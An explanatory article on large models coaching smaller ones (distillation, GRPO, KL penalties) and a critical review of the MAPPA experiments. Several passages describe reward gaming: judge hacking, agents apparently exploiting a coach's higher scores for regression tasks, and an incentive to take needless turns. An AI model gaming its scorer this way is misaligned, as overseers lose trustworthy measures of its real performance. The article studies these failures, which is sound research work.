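# Strong teacher models training smaller specialised models: what coaching can and cannot bootstrap

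## How a large model trains a small one

A large language model can help train a smaller one by writing solutions for it to copy, marking its attempts, or setting it exercises. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. The usual purpose is to produce a specialised model that runs on local hardware, costs less per answer and takes less work to update. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, a small model with strong training often outperforms a larger general model in the field it was trained for.

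It is unclear whether a teacher can train a student to do what the teacher cannot. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so a teacher might bring a student past its own level just by marking the student's work. But a student that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's errors, and a teacher that cannot solve a problem may mark the answers wrongly. The evidence is hard to interpret because many training runs also use ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or a measured outcome. When a student trained with both a teacher and ground truth improves, the improvement may come from the ground truth.

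### Five things a teacher can supply

| The teacher supplies | Whose attempts the student learns from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The teacher's | Writing every solution in full |
| Next-token probabilities | The teacher's or the student's own | One reading of each text by the teacher, and access to its probabilities |
| Scores | The student's own | Many student attempts, and at least one token of teacher output for each |
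| Written critiques | The student's own | A written comment on each attempt, and a further step to turn it into training |
| Practice tasks | The student's own, or the teacher's if it also writes the solutions | Writing the tasks and checking them |

A worked example is a complete solution written by the teacher. The standard way to use one is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the student gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the solution. The method needs only text, so it works even with a teacher available only through a paid interface. Writing the text takes the most resources. Thinking Machines Lab used 400,000 model-written solutions to bring an 8-billion-parameter student to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about 2 million.

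Worked examples also cover only the situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early slip that the teacher never makes, its training doesn't cover the next step. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a classical result that a small error rate ε on the teacher's path can, in the worst case, grow into a loss of order εT² over T steps. This is because a slip can come at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps after it. A stronger teacher also doesn't always write better examples. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading teacher's long reasoning.

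The next channel is the teacher's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its probabilities also rank the tokens it did not choose. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those the teacher assigns given the same preceding text. Forward and reverse KL are two ways to measure the gap. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. Training penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. The signal therefore measures the student's agreement with the teacher at each token, and it reflects correctness only to the extent that the teacher is correct.

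An attempt of N tokens yields N corrections in this way, while a single final mark yields one. The extra feedback reduces the compute needed to train the student. In figures from the Qwen3 developers, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%. Song and Zheng point out that the 1,800 hours exclude building the teacher. Including that work can reverse a comparison. In one study they review, merging specialist teachers into a single student took less than a fifth as much compute as reinforcement learning in each domain, but 1.14 to 1.19 times as much when training the specialists was included. A better teacher is also not enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if teacher and student reason in compatible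 ways and the teacher offers capabilities that are new to the student.

A score is a single number for an attempt or for part of one. A judge returns a verdict on the output and nothing else. A coach sees the student's context and results and marks individual actions, and a mark for one action is a process reward. Marking can be very cheap. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, allow the judge only the words "yes" and "no" on the student's reasoning, and compute the reward from the probabilities of those two words:

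reward = σ( (log p(yes) − log p(no)) / τ )

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the reward reacts. With τ = 1, the reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so a judge that puts 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no" gives 0.75. Rewards below a set threshold count as zero. The judge never has to write a solution. A coach costs more. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) describe MAPPA, a system that coaches teams of small models. They put the coach's bill at 50 to 150 dollars for a run of about 3,000 to 10,000 calls, which looks high for the token prices they quote.

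A written critique explains what went wrong, but it must be converted into numbers before it can train the student. The simplest approach is to use only a score, as in MAPPA, where the coach writes a full assessment of each action but only the assessment's score trains the student. Song and Zheng describe a method that keeps more of the critique's content. A frozen copy of the student receives the critique in its prompt, which changes the copy's next-token probabilities. The student then trains to match those probabilities without seeing the critique.

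A teacher can also write exercises for the student to solve. Self-Instruct, one of the methods that van Duijn and colleagues describe, starts from a few human-written instructions and has a model generate new ones in repeated rounds. Tasks for agents, which use tools over many steps, need more parts: a user's request, the tools, the tools' replies and a check on the result. Typical pipelines discard whatever fails the check. One pipeline in the same book makes question-and-answer pairs steadily harder until a leading web agent fails. Because the pipeline builds each question together with its answer, it can provide an answer key even for questions that a strong model gets wrong.

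### One reinforcement-learning update

Reinforcement learning turns scores into a changed student. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), begins by having the student attempt the same problem several times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the attempts differ. Suppose the student makes four attempts and a judge scores them 8, 4, 4 and 0 out of 10. The average is 4, and subtracting it leaves +4, 0, 0 and −4. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 2.83. The result is the advantage of each attempt, which Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, define as:

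advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The four advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes each token of the attempt that scored 8 a little more probable in its context, and each token of the attempt that scored 0 a little less probable. The two attempts that scored 4 have no effect. In a weaker group, with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0, training would make the attempts that scored 4 more probable, because an attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. GRPO also limits the size of each step. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion (20% in the runs of Jayadas and colleagues), moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

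If all four attempts score 4, the average is 4 and every difference is zero, so the scores contribute nothing to the update. The same is true if all four score 8 or all four score 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the score-driven part of the update vanishes whenever the scores in a group are equal. Some other algorithms subtract the average score across a batch of different tasks. Four equal scores can then make all four attempts more likely or all four less likely, but they still don't favour any one of the four over the others.

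The problem is common because small models often fail every attempt at a hard question. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with five attempts per question and no teacher in the training loop. One reward gave 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else, while two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. After at most 180 training steps, the runs with the all-or-nothing reward averaged 27.1% exactly correct answers, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the runs with partial credit and 9.2% for the untrained model. Partial credit probably helped because it can give different wrong answers different scores, though the team did not record how often all five scores were equal. The study covers only one model and three random seeds, and one of the all-or-nothing runs recovered later. A full run cost $120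 to $140 in rented computing.

A teacher's scores could act as partial credit, turning four failed attempts marked 0, 0, 0 and 0 into 8, 4, 4 and 0. The teacher does not need to know the answer to do this, but it must rank the attempts correctly, which may or may not be easier. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead adds correct teacher-written solutions for problems where every student attempt failed, which is possible only when the teacher can solve them.

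### The KL penalty

Many recipes also charge the student for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximises:

average score − β × KL(student ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that distance. In practice, for each token, the training program subtracts the logarithm of the starting model's probability from the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the starting model gave 0.05, the difference is about 2.3. With β = 0.01, the penalty for that token is 0.023, on a scale where a perfect attempt scores 1.

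*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as discouraging the student from raising the probability of answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The student that best balances score against penalty is the starting model reweighted towards high-scoring answers, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a long correct solution can be so improbable that the student never writes it. With or without the penalty, a score can only reinforce something the student has written.

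The penalty is usually added because a student trained on the scores alone may exploit their errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It only partly prevents this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all failed to stop judge hacking, in which the judge's score for the student rises but the student's true performance does not. The penalty can matter more for keeping training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it when the only reward came at the end of an attempt, although that penalty held the student close to the model that had just produced the attempts, not to the starting model.

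### Pass@1 and pass@k

Because reinforcement learning strengthens what the student already produces now and then, a test has to separate occasional success from regular success. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student with a 10% chance per attempt therefore has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight.

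Two students with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@8 scores. For example, one student might solve half of the problems every time and the other half never, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second has a pass@8 of 99.6%. Good scoring could bring the second student close to 100% on a single attempt by reinforcing its successful attempts, but the first has none to reinforce on the problems it fails. Similarly, a student may beat its teacher's pass@1 without solving any problem that the teacher could not have solved in eight tries.

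### What it means to exceed a teacher

In the strictest sense, a student surpasses its teacher when it is more accurate on one attempt than the teacher is when doing the task itself, with equal tools and an equal budget for both models. Song and Zheng report a distillation method whose students exceeded their teachers' published scores when student and teacher were the same size, or when there were several teachers. When student and teacher differed in size, the student scored below the teacher. Even a clear win does not show whether the extra ability came from the teacher or from ground truth.

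A student can also reach higher accuracy with extra tools or agents. Three small models with a code interpreter, as in one of the MAPPA experiments, might beat a large model that answers alone. Part of the difference would then come from the interpreter and the use of several models, so a fair test would give the teacher the same setup.

Companies often want equal accuracy at lower cost, which requires no new ability. Where answers can be checked reliably, the savings can also be used to raise accuracy. If the student costs a tenth as much per attempt, it can make ten attempts for the price of one from the teacher, so its pass@10 should be compared with the teacher's pass@1.

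Raising accuracy on only one narrow task is easier, and the teacher may contribute little to the gain. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original model as a teacher to restore the lost behaviour, and the student finished at 41% on the documents and 83% on instructions. The student scored 23 points higher than its teacher on the documents, which the teacher had never seen.

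### When the supervisor is the weaker model

Two neighbouring fields study supervisors that are weaker than the model they supervise. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. The usual explanation is that the student already learned much of the ability in earlier training, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out.

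Scalable oversight covers methods that let a supervisor judge work it could not reliably judge on its own. The supervisor might read a debate between two models about the work, or have an assistant model search the work for flaws.

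## The MAPPA experiments and the claim they led to

The claim that a student model can outperform its coach comes from the MAPPA project, in which a large model scores the actions of several small ones. In January 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that the coach "bootstraps capabilities it cannot itself achieve through direct inference", meaning by doing the task itself. They expect a team of trained specialists to beat the large model on accuracy and cost. In their experiments, small models improved under a coach, but the researchers never ran the coach on the same problems.

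MAPPA trains a team of agents, each a language model with its own role. The agents start as copies of one small model, and training then updates each copy separately. Training a single model on a new skill can damage its older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and using separate copies keeps one agent's training from damaging another. But a team is harder to train. When it fails, the result does not show which agent was responsible, a problem called credit assignment. A team also takes minutes or hours to finish a task, so a single judgment at the end gives the agents little to learn from. MAPPA addresses both problems by scoring every action.

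### Two teams of three agents

In the mathematics team, a Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor can write and run Python to check it, and a Verifier gives the final answer. Each output is limited to 4,000 tokens, including the model's private reasoning, so an agent that reasons for too long reaches the limit before it answers.

Li and colleagues built two versions of this team. One used Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The other used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model already trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained the teams on 512 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024 and tested them on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 32 problems from the AMC, a slightly easier competition. The coach was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper general models.

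The second team worked on DSBench, a set of tasks in the style of Kaggle's machine-learning contests. Each task supplies a table of cases with known outcomes and a second table whose outcomes the team must predict. A Data Engineer prepares both tables, a Modeler trains a predictive model on the first, and an Analyst applies that model to the second and saves the predictions. The agents are all copies of Qwen3-4B and pass on their work as files in a shared folder. They trained on 64 tasks and were tested on six others. Li and colleagues used a stronger coach for this team, but they identify it as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main text and as a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in the list of settings.

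### How a score changes an agent

After each action, the coach receives the agent's role and input, what the agent wrote, and any output or error message from its code. The coach then writes an assessment and scores the action from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because ratings out of ten are common in the coach's training text.

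For the last agent's final action, the coach also sees the ground truth. In mathematics this is the correct answer, and the coach must state whether the Verifier's answer matches it. In data science it is the measured quality of the predictions. Li and colleagues say that MAPPA can also work without ground truth, but all their reported results come from runs that used it.

The training program turns the scores into updates in three steps:

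reward = score / 10 − β × KL(student ‖ starting model)

return = the action's reward + the rewards of the same agent's later actions

advantage = (return − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The first line includes the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.01. If an action scores 7 and the divergence over its tokens is 2, the reward is 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68. The second line gives an early action some credit for what the same agent does next. The third line averages over every action by every agent in the batch. The advantages then update each agent as in GRPO, with each change in probability limited to 20%.

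The sum in the second line includes only one agent's own actions, so a good result for the Analyst adds nothing to the Data Engineer's return. The coach alone must therefore divide credit among the agents.

The sum also has a side effect that Li and colleagues do not discuss. Because scores are never negative, an agent can raise its return by taking more turns. A Code Executor that takes two turns with scores of 5 gets a return of 1.0 for its first action, while one that takes a single turn with a score of 9 gets 0.9. This gives the Code Executor some incentive to run code and take another turn even when the problem doesn't need it.

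Li and colleagues used these advantages in REINFORCE++, which they chose over GRPO because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same input. In a team, only the first agent gets the same input every time. Suppose the Problem Solver writes a sound draft in one attempt and a confused draft in the next, and the Code Executor then scores 8 and 3. GRPO would attribute the difference to the Code Executor. Freezing the earlier agents' output and training one agent at a time would make the inputs equal, but it would require separate runs for each agent and prevent the agents from adapting to one another.

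REINFORCE++ avoids assuming equal inputs by averaging over the whole batch. But the batch mixes different problems and roles, so the comparison is fair only if the coach accounts for what each agent had to work with. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to support their choice of REINFORCE++ and report no GRPO run for comparison.

### The missing file

The project page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, illustrates credit assignment with a missing file. The Data Engineer should save the training data, the training outcomes, and the prepared test data (X_test.pkl), but it saves only the first two. The Modeler needs only those two files, so it trains and saves its model without trouble. The Analyst then tries to load X_test.pkl, and its program stops with a "file not found" error.

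The coach reads the output of the earlier agents' code, sees that X_test.pkl was not among the saved files, and gives the Data Engineer 3, the Modeler 8 and the Analyst 6. It does not need to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A reward based only on the outcome would give all three agents zero, including the Analyst, whose attempt to load the file was correct. The failed run still provides useful training because the coach's scores separate the agent that made the mistake from the two that did their jobs.

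But this case needed little judgment from the coach, because its prompt states that a missing X_test.pkl is the Data Engineer's fault and a missing model file is the Modeler's. The same prompt contains a scoring guide that conflicts with those rules. The guide recommends 2 or 3 for code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure, and 6 or 7 for code that ran and saved most of its files. A coach that followed it literally could give the Analyst 3 and the Data Engineer 6.

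Another of the published evaluations is better evidence of the coach's ability. A Data Engineer was preparing medical records for predicting strokes. It listed the columns to process before creating two new ones, so its program dropped the new columns without crashing. No rule in the prompt covers this mistake, but the coach found it by reading the code and gave the action 6 out of 10.

In mathematics there is no trail of files, so the coach has to judge the reasoning itself. One problem asked for the number of rectangles with corners on a regular twelve-sided figure. The Problem Solver saw that the diagonals of such a rectangle must be diameters of the surrounding circle, but wrongly assumed that they must also be perpendicular. It found a counterexample, then dropped the whole idea and got stuck. The coach gave it 8 out of 10 for testing and correcting its own assumption. This rewards a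 habit that may help on other problems, but it also gives a high score to an attempt that reached no answer.

Li and colleagues do not measure how often the coach blames the right agent. At present, the coach criticises everything that could be better without determining which faults affected the result. To tie its scores more closely to results, they propose a method called reward backpropagation, which they have not yet tested. The coach would start from the final outcome and work backwards, estimating how much of it the last agent's action explains and passing the unexplained part to the agent before. Each action's reward would combine its share of the outcome with its ordinary score.

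### Results in mathematics

Li and colleagues ran every test problem four times and averaged the results, for a total of 120 attempts on AIME 2025 and 128 on the AMC. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Team | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 59 of 120 (49.2%) | 80 of 120 (66.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 100 of 128 (78.1%) | 110 of 128 (85.9%) |
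| 1.5-billion model | AIME 2025 | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 35 of 120 (29.2%) |
| 1.5-billion model | AMC | 78 of 128 (60.9%) | 100 of 128 (78.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B, each agent sees only the previous agent's output | AIME 2025 | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B, each agent sees only the previous agent's output | AMC | 93 of 128 (72.7%) | 98 of 128 (76.6%) |

Each row comes from a single training run. The right-hand column shows the best checkpoint, the saved version of the team that scored highest on that particular test. Li and colleagues tested a version every four training steps, so a run of 106 steps gives about 26 versions to choose from. They acknowledge that picking the best one may make the results look too good.

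By a rough calculation, chance could plausibly move a team's score by about 3 points from one test to the next, given 30 problems and four attempts at each. The best of 26 tests would then be about 6 points above the true level even if the team had learned nothing. This could explain the smaller model's 5-point gain on AIME and the gains in the last two rows. The Qwen3-4B team's 17.5-point gain and the smaller model's gain on the AMC are too large to explain this way. Both teams probably did improve, though by less than the table suggests.

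After training, the Qwen3-4B Code Executor also ran code more often, and all three Qwen3-4B agents wrote shorter answers. Shorter answers help because an agent that reaches the 4,000-token limit may pass on an incomplete solution or none. The coach was instructed to consider whether the agent had stayed within the limit, so part of the gain may have come from the agents learning to solve problems they could already solve in fewer tokens.

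The run with restricted information fits this explanation. Its agents already wrote shorter answers and used more code before training, and they gained only 5.8 points on AIME. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 points on the AMC with little change in answer length or tool use, so shorter answers cannot explain every improvement.

### Results in data science

The data-science team succeeds if it produces a usable file of predictions, whatever their quality. Li and colleagues ran each of the six test tasks four times. Four of the tasks were classification (predicting a category, such as whether a patient will have a stroke) and two were regression (predicting a number).

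| Successful runs | Before training | Epoch 11 (best) | Epoch 21 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| All | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

An epoch is one pass through the training tasks. The improvement from 50.0% to 66.7% amounts to four more successful runs. The paper's current abstract reports a gain of 12.5 points, but its detailed results and the abstract of *MAPPA*, the version listed by the ICLR conference, report 16.7.

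Choosing the best checkpoint matters even more here. The team took the test after every second training step, 42 times in all. If training had no effect and every run had a 50% chance of success, the best of 42 tests would average about 17 successes. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so results vary less than in this simple model, but a peak of 16 is still weak evidence of learning.

Li and colleagues also report large gains in prediction quality. On regression tasks, for example, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical prediction error, fell from 24.9% to 14.6% of the range of the true values. But these figures count every failed run as an error of 50%. Among successful runs alone, the error fell only from 9.8% to 9.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the two extra runs that produced predictions.

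Accuracy on classification tasks rose more clearly, from 69.0% to 88.9% among successful runs. But the first figure comes from seven runs and the second from nine, and the nine may have included more of the easier tasks.

### Higher scores for regression

After epoch 11, classification success fell back to its starting level, while regression success held its gain. The error among successful regression runs kept shrinking, from 9.5% to 8.0%. Li and colleagues found that the coach had rated actions on regression tasks higher than those on classification tasks throughout. Before training, the difference was 1.15 points for the Data Engineer, 0.51 for the Modeler and 1.80 for the Analyst. By epoch 21, the Data Engineer's difference had grown to 1.67 and the Analyst's had shrunk to 0.77. The project page describes this as a preference that nobody programmed and that the agents discovered and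 exploited.

The evidence for that account is thin. Classification successes fell only from nine to seven. The coach may also have been right to score regression higher, since the untrained team succeeded in 5 of 8 regression runs but only 7 of 16 classification runs.

Some of the preference may come from the coach's instructions, which cap the Analyst's score according to the measured result. On regression tasks, an RMSE between 10% and 25% of the range allows a score of up to 8. A model that always predicts the average can reach that level, because its error is about 17% of the range if the true values follow a bell curve and span six standard deviations. On classification tasks, the cap depends on how reliably the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A model that guesses at random gets this right half the time, which caps the Analyst's score at 3. These caps apply only to the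 Analyst, so they do not explain the Data Engineer's higher scores.

It is also unclear how the higher scores would have drawn the agents towards regression, because the agents do not choose their tasks. If the coach added one point to every action on a regression task, good or bad, training would make whatever the agents did there more likely. Over many attempts these effects would cancel out, because making one action more likely makes the alternatives less likely. With two attempts per task, as in these runs, they would cancel only partly and add noise to the training. A steady drift towards regression would need another cause, such as a coach that distinguishes good work from bad more reliably on regression tasks.

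Between epochs 11 and 21, the Data Engineer's average score rose from 5.09 to 5.60, while the team's successes fell from 16 to 14. This pattern fits judge hacking, but two runs are too few to establish it.

The coach could not have detected any of this because it had no memory of its earlier scores. A follow-up project, *Agent-as-a-Coach*, gives the coach a memory, running statistics on its own scores, and the ability to write notes to itself and reason over several turns before it decides, so it can check whether it has been favouring one type of task. In preliminary experiments with the same kind of data-science team, performance on the two types of task moved in opposite directions over time. The project's abstract interprets this as the coach rebalancing the training, which a coach without memory could not do. The swings suggest that the coach's memory affects what the agents learn, but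 alternating gains in two skills do not necessarily make the team better, and the abstract reports no gain in overall success.

### Did the agents surpass their coach?

Li and colleagues make their claim in a discussion of why coaching should work, and offer it as a perspective on future systems. Their reasons are that the coach sees the results of an action, which the agent could not see when it acted, and that criticising an action is easier than choosing one. They expect weaker models to be useful coaches too, for the same reasons, though with noisier scores. No experiment in the paper varies the strength of the coach.

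Published mathematics scores allow a rough comparison. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists 72.0% on AIME 2025 for the general release of the coach and 78.0% for an earlier preview, with one attempt per problem. The Qwen developers' 2025 technical report gives 65.6% for Qwen3-4B working alone, with a limit of more than 30,000 tokens.

| System | Output limit | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
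| Three Qwen3-4B agents, untrained | 4,000 tokens per output | 49.2% |
| Three Qwen3-4B agents, best checkpoint | 4,000 tokens per output | 66.7% |
| One Qwen3-4B, untrained by MAPPA | More than 30,000 tokens | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | Up to 64,000 tokens | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 preview | Up to 64,000 tokens | 78.0% |

On these figures, the trained team did not surpass its coach. It finished 5 points below the general release, even with three agents, a code interpreter and a favourably chosen checkpoint. It finished only about 1 point above a single copy of its own starting model given more tokens to reason with. Most of the 17.5-point gain could therefore be ability the model already had but could not show within the 4,000-token limit. Recovering that ability in short outputs is useful because they take less compute, but the coach did not have to teach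 any new mathematics to do it.

The comparison may even overstate how well the team did. The example commands on the code page for *MAPPA* start from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a later version of the model, for which the Qwen developers report 81.3% with a long limit. If the published run used that version, the trained team scored well below its own starting model. According to the code page, the second agent also sees the coach's feedback on the first agent's work, although the prompts printed in the paper have no place for it. If the agents received this feedback during the test as well, they were tested with the coach's help.

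The token limit could also favour the team. Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably score below 72.0% if it had to stop after 4,000 tokens, and might then score lower than the trained team. That would support the narrower claim that coaching can produce small models that do better than their coach when outputs are short.

The coach also had help with the scoring. The Verifier's scores directly reflected the correct answer. The other two agents' scores did not, but the training problems came from competitions held between 1983 and 2024, whose answers have long been on the web. Gemini's own training data may have included many of them, so it could have scored the agents' work against answers it had memorised. In the rectangle problem, for example, it could tell the Problem Solver's useful idea from the false one by using the fact that any two diameters give a rectangle. Its success as a coach on such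 problems is little evidence of how well it would coach on problems it could not solve.

A similar comparison isn't possible for data science, because Li and colleagues do not report how either possible coach performs on the six test tasks. The untrained agents often failed to produce any predictions. A much larger model would probably produce them more often, so it could probably reach a success rate of 66.7%.

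### An experiment that would test the claim

The simplest missing measurement is how well the coach solves the problems itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash could take all three roles on the same 30 problems, with the same code interpreter and the same 4,000-token limit. Four attempts at each problem would need about 360 calls, or somewhat more if the Code Executor takes several turns. That is a small fraction of the coach calls in one training run. A second test should let the coach work alone with its normal token limit. The untrained Qwen3-4B team should also run with a higher token limit, to show how much of the gain from training was ability the models already had but couldn't show within 4,000 tokens.

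Separating the coach's contribution from that of the correct answers requires new training runs. One group of teams would learn only from the coach's scores, with no correct answers at any stage, a second only from correct answers, and a third from both. The training problems would be written after the coach's own training ended, so that it could not remember the answers. Each group needs several runs with different random seeds, and one set of problems should be used to select the checkpoint and another, larger set to compute the final score. With five runs per group, each taking the 8 to 12 hours on eight GPUs that Li and colleagues report, this would take roughly 1,000 to 1,400 GPU hours.

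The most informative test problems are those that the coach fails even in many attempts, for example 64. If teams trained only on the coach's scores solve a fair share of these problems, while the untrained team fails them even with many attempts and the coach fails them even with the same tools as the teams, then the coach helped create an ability that neither it nor the starting model had. If only the teams that saw correct answers solve them, the new ability came from the ground truth.

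## Theory: when feedback can teach what the teacher cannot do

Li and colleagues argued that a coach might train a student past the coach's own level because criticising an action is easier than choosing one, and because the coach sees what the action led to. Both reasons hold under certain conditions, many of which researchers have worked out in a simpler setting where one model answers questions and a judge scores the answers.

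### When checking is easier than producing

A finished sudoku takes much less time to check than to solve. Trivia is different, because someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that writes answers and g the model that checks them. The checker scores f's answers to each question, and a rule turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Then:

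gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers weighted by g − accuracy of f's answers unweighted

The gap is positive if, among f's own answers to each question, the correct ones tend to get higher weights. The checker doesn't have to be able to write a correct answer. The student gains the full gap only if training makes it reproduce the weighted answers exactly.

Song and colleagues mostly tested models that checked their own work. On factual questions, Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly, and selecting the answers it rated best added less than one point. On small sudoku puzzles the same model solved only 9%, but selection added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing on sudoku. The gain from selection can therefore vanish because checking requires the same knowledge as answering, or because the model cannot carry out a check that is easy in principle. The models date from 2023 and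 2024, and newer ones can probably check much more.

Song and colleagues also paired different models, which is closer to coaching. A stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a stronger writer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The gap therefore shrinks as a student improves. A large teacher can also check a small student's facts because it knows more of them, but then it could have answered the questions itself. To train a student beyond the teacher's own level, the teacher needs a task that it checks better than it performs.

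### Judging after the result

A coach that reads a program before it runs has to predict whether it will work. After the run, the coach can read the error message, as the MAPPA coach did when the Analyst could not find its file. The result helps the coach judge an action if good and bad actions usually lead to different results.

A program that runs without errors may still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect scoring, reports that tests of computer programs tend to err by accepting bad programs. On one benchmark, an 80-fold increase in the number of tests cut measured success rates by up to 29%.

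The teacher would also have this advantage if it did the task itself with the same tools, because it could run its code, read the error and try again. But coaching can also teach the student to make the right choice the first time. This saves attempts and matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

### A coach that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a student gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, and a coach accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the coach accepts 24 of the 30 right answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. If the student learns to reproduce the 38 accepted answers in the same proportions, it will be right 63% of the time (24 out of 38).

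What happens next depends on whether the coach repeats its mistakes:

| Accuracy | Coach's errors redrawn each round | Coach repeats the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 63% | 63% |
| After round 2 | 87% | 63% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 63% |

In the middle column, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

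The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the coach accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Here the factor is the first rate divided by the second, 80/20 = 4. Accuracy rises whenever the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, no matter how often the coach can answer the question itself. If the coach is right in only half of its own attempts, the student overtakes it in the first round.

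In the right-hand column, the student has learned to give only answers the coach accepts, including some that are wrong. The coach has nothing left to reject, so learning stops. A perfect coach would also accept everything from a perfect student, so the acceptance rate cannot reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Its remedy is to audit some answers for correctness.

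The calculation also assumes that the student has a 30% chance of solving each question, rather than always solving 30% of them and never solving the rest.

A teacher might check a student's answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. Suppose the teacher gets the right answer in 40% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. It will accept a right answer at least four times as often as any particular wrong one. Over several rounds of training, the student's accuracy can approach 100% while the teacher's pass@1 stays at 40%. But the student is only converging on the teacher's most common answer, which the teacher could have found by majority vote over its own attempts. If that answer is wrong, the student will still converge on it, provided the student sometimes gives it.

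### Random and systematic errors

The same condition appears in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a judge that makes random errors at fixed rates. On average, the advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong attempt by:

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / standard deviation of the verdicts

For the coach above, this is 0.6 / 0.49, or about 1.2. In Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy rises towards 100% if the difference between the two rates is positive and falls towards zero if it is negative. If the rates are equal, the student drifts without learning. The amount of noise affects only the speed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, learning turned into unlearning at the predicted point.

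Noise does more damage in practice than this analysis suggests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the programming model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. When the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by only 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. A KL penalty, which MAPPA uses, can keep accuracy permanently below 100% because it pulls the student back towards its starting point. Some models also tolerate noise much better than others. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by about 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though the rule predicts only slower learning at that level.

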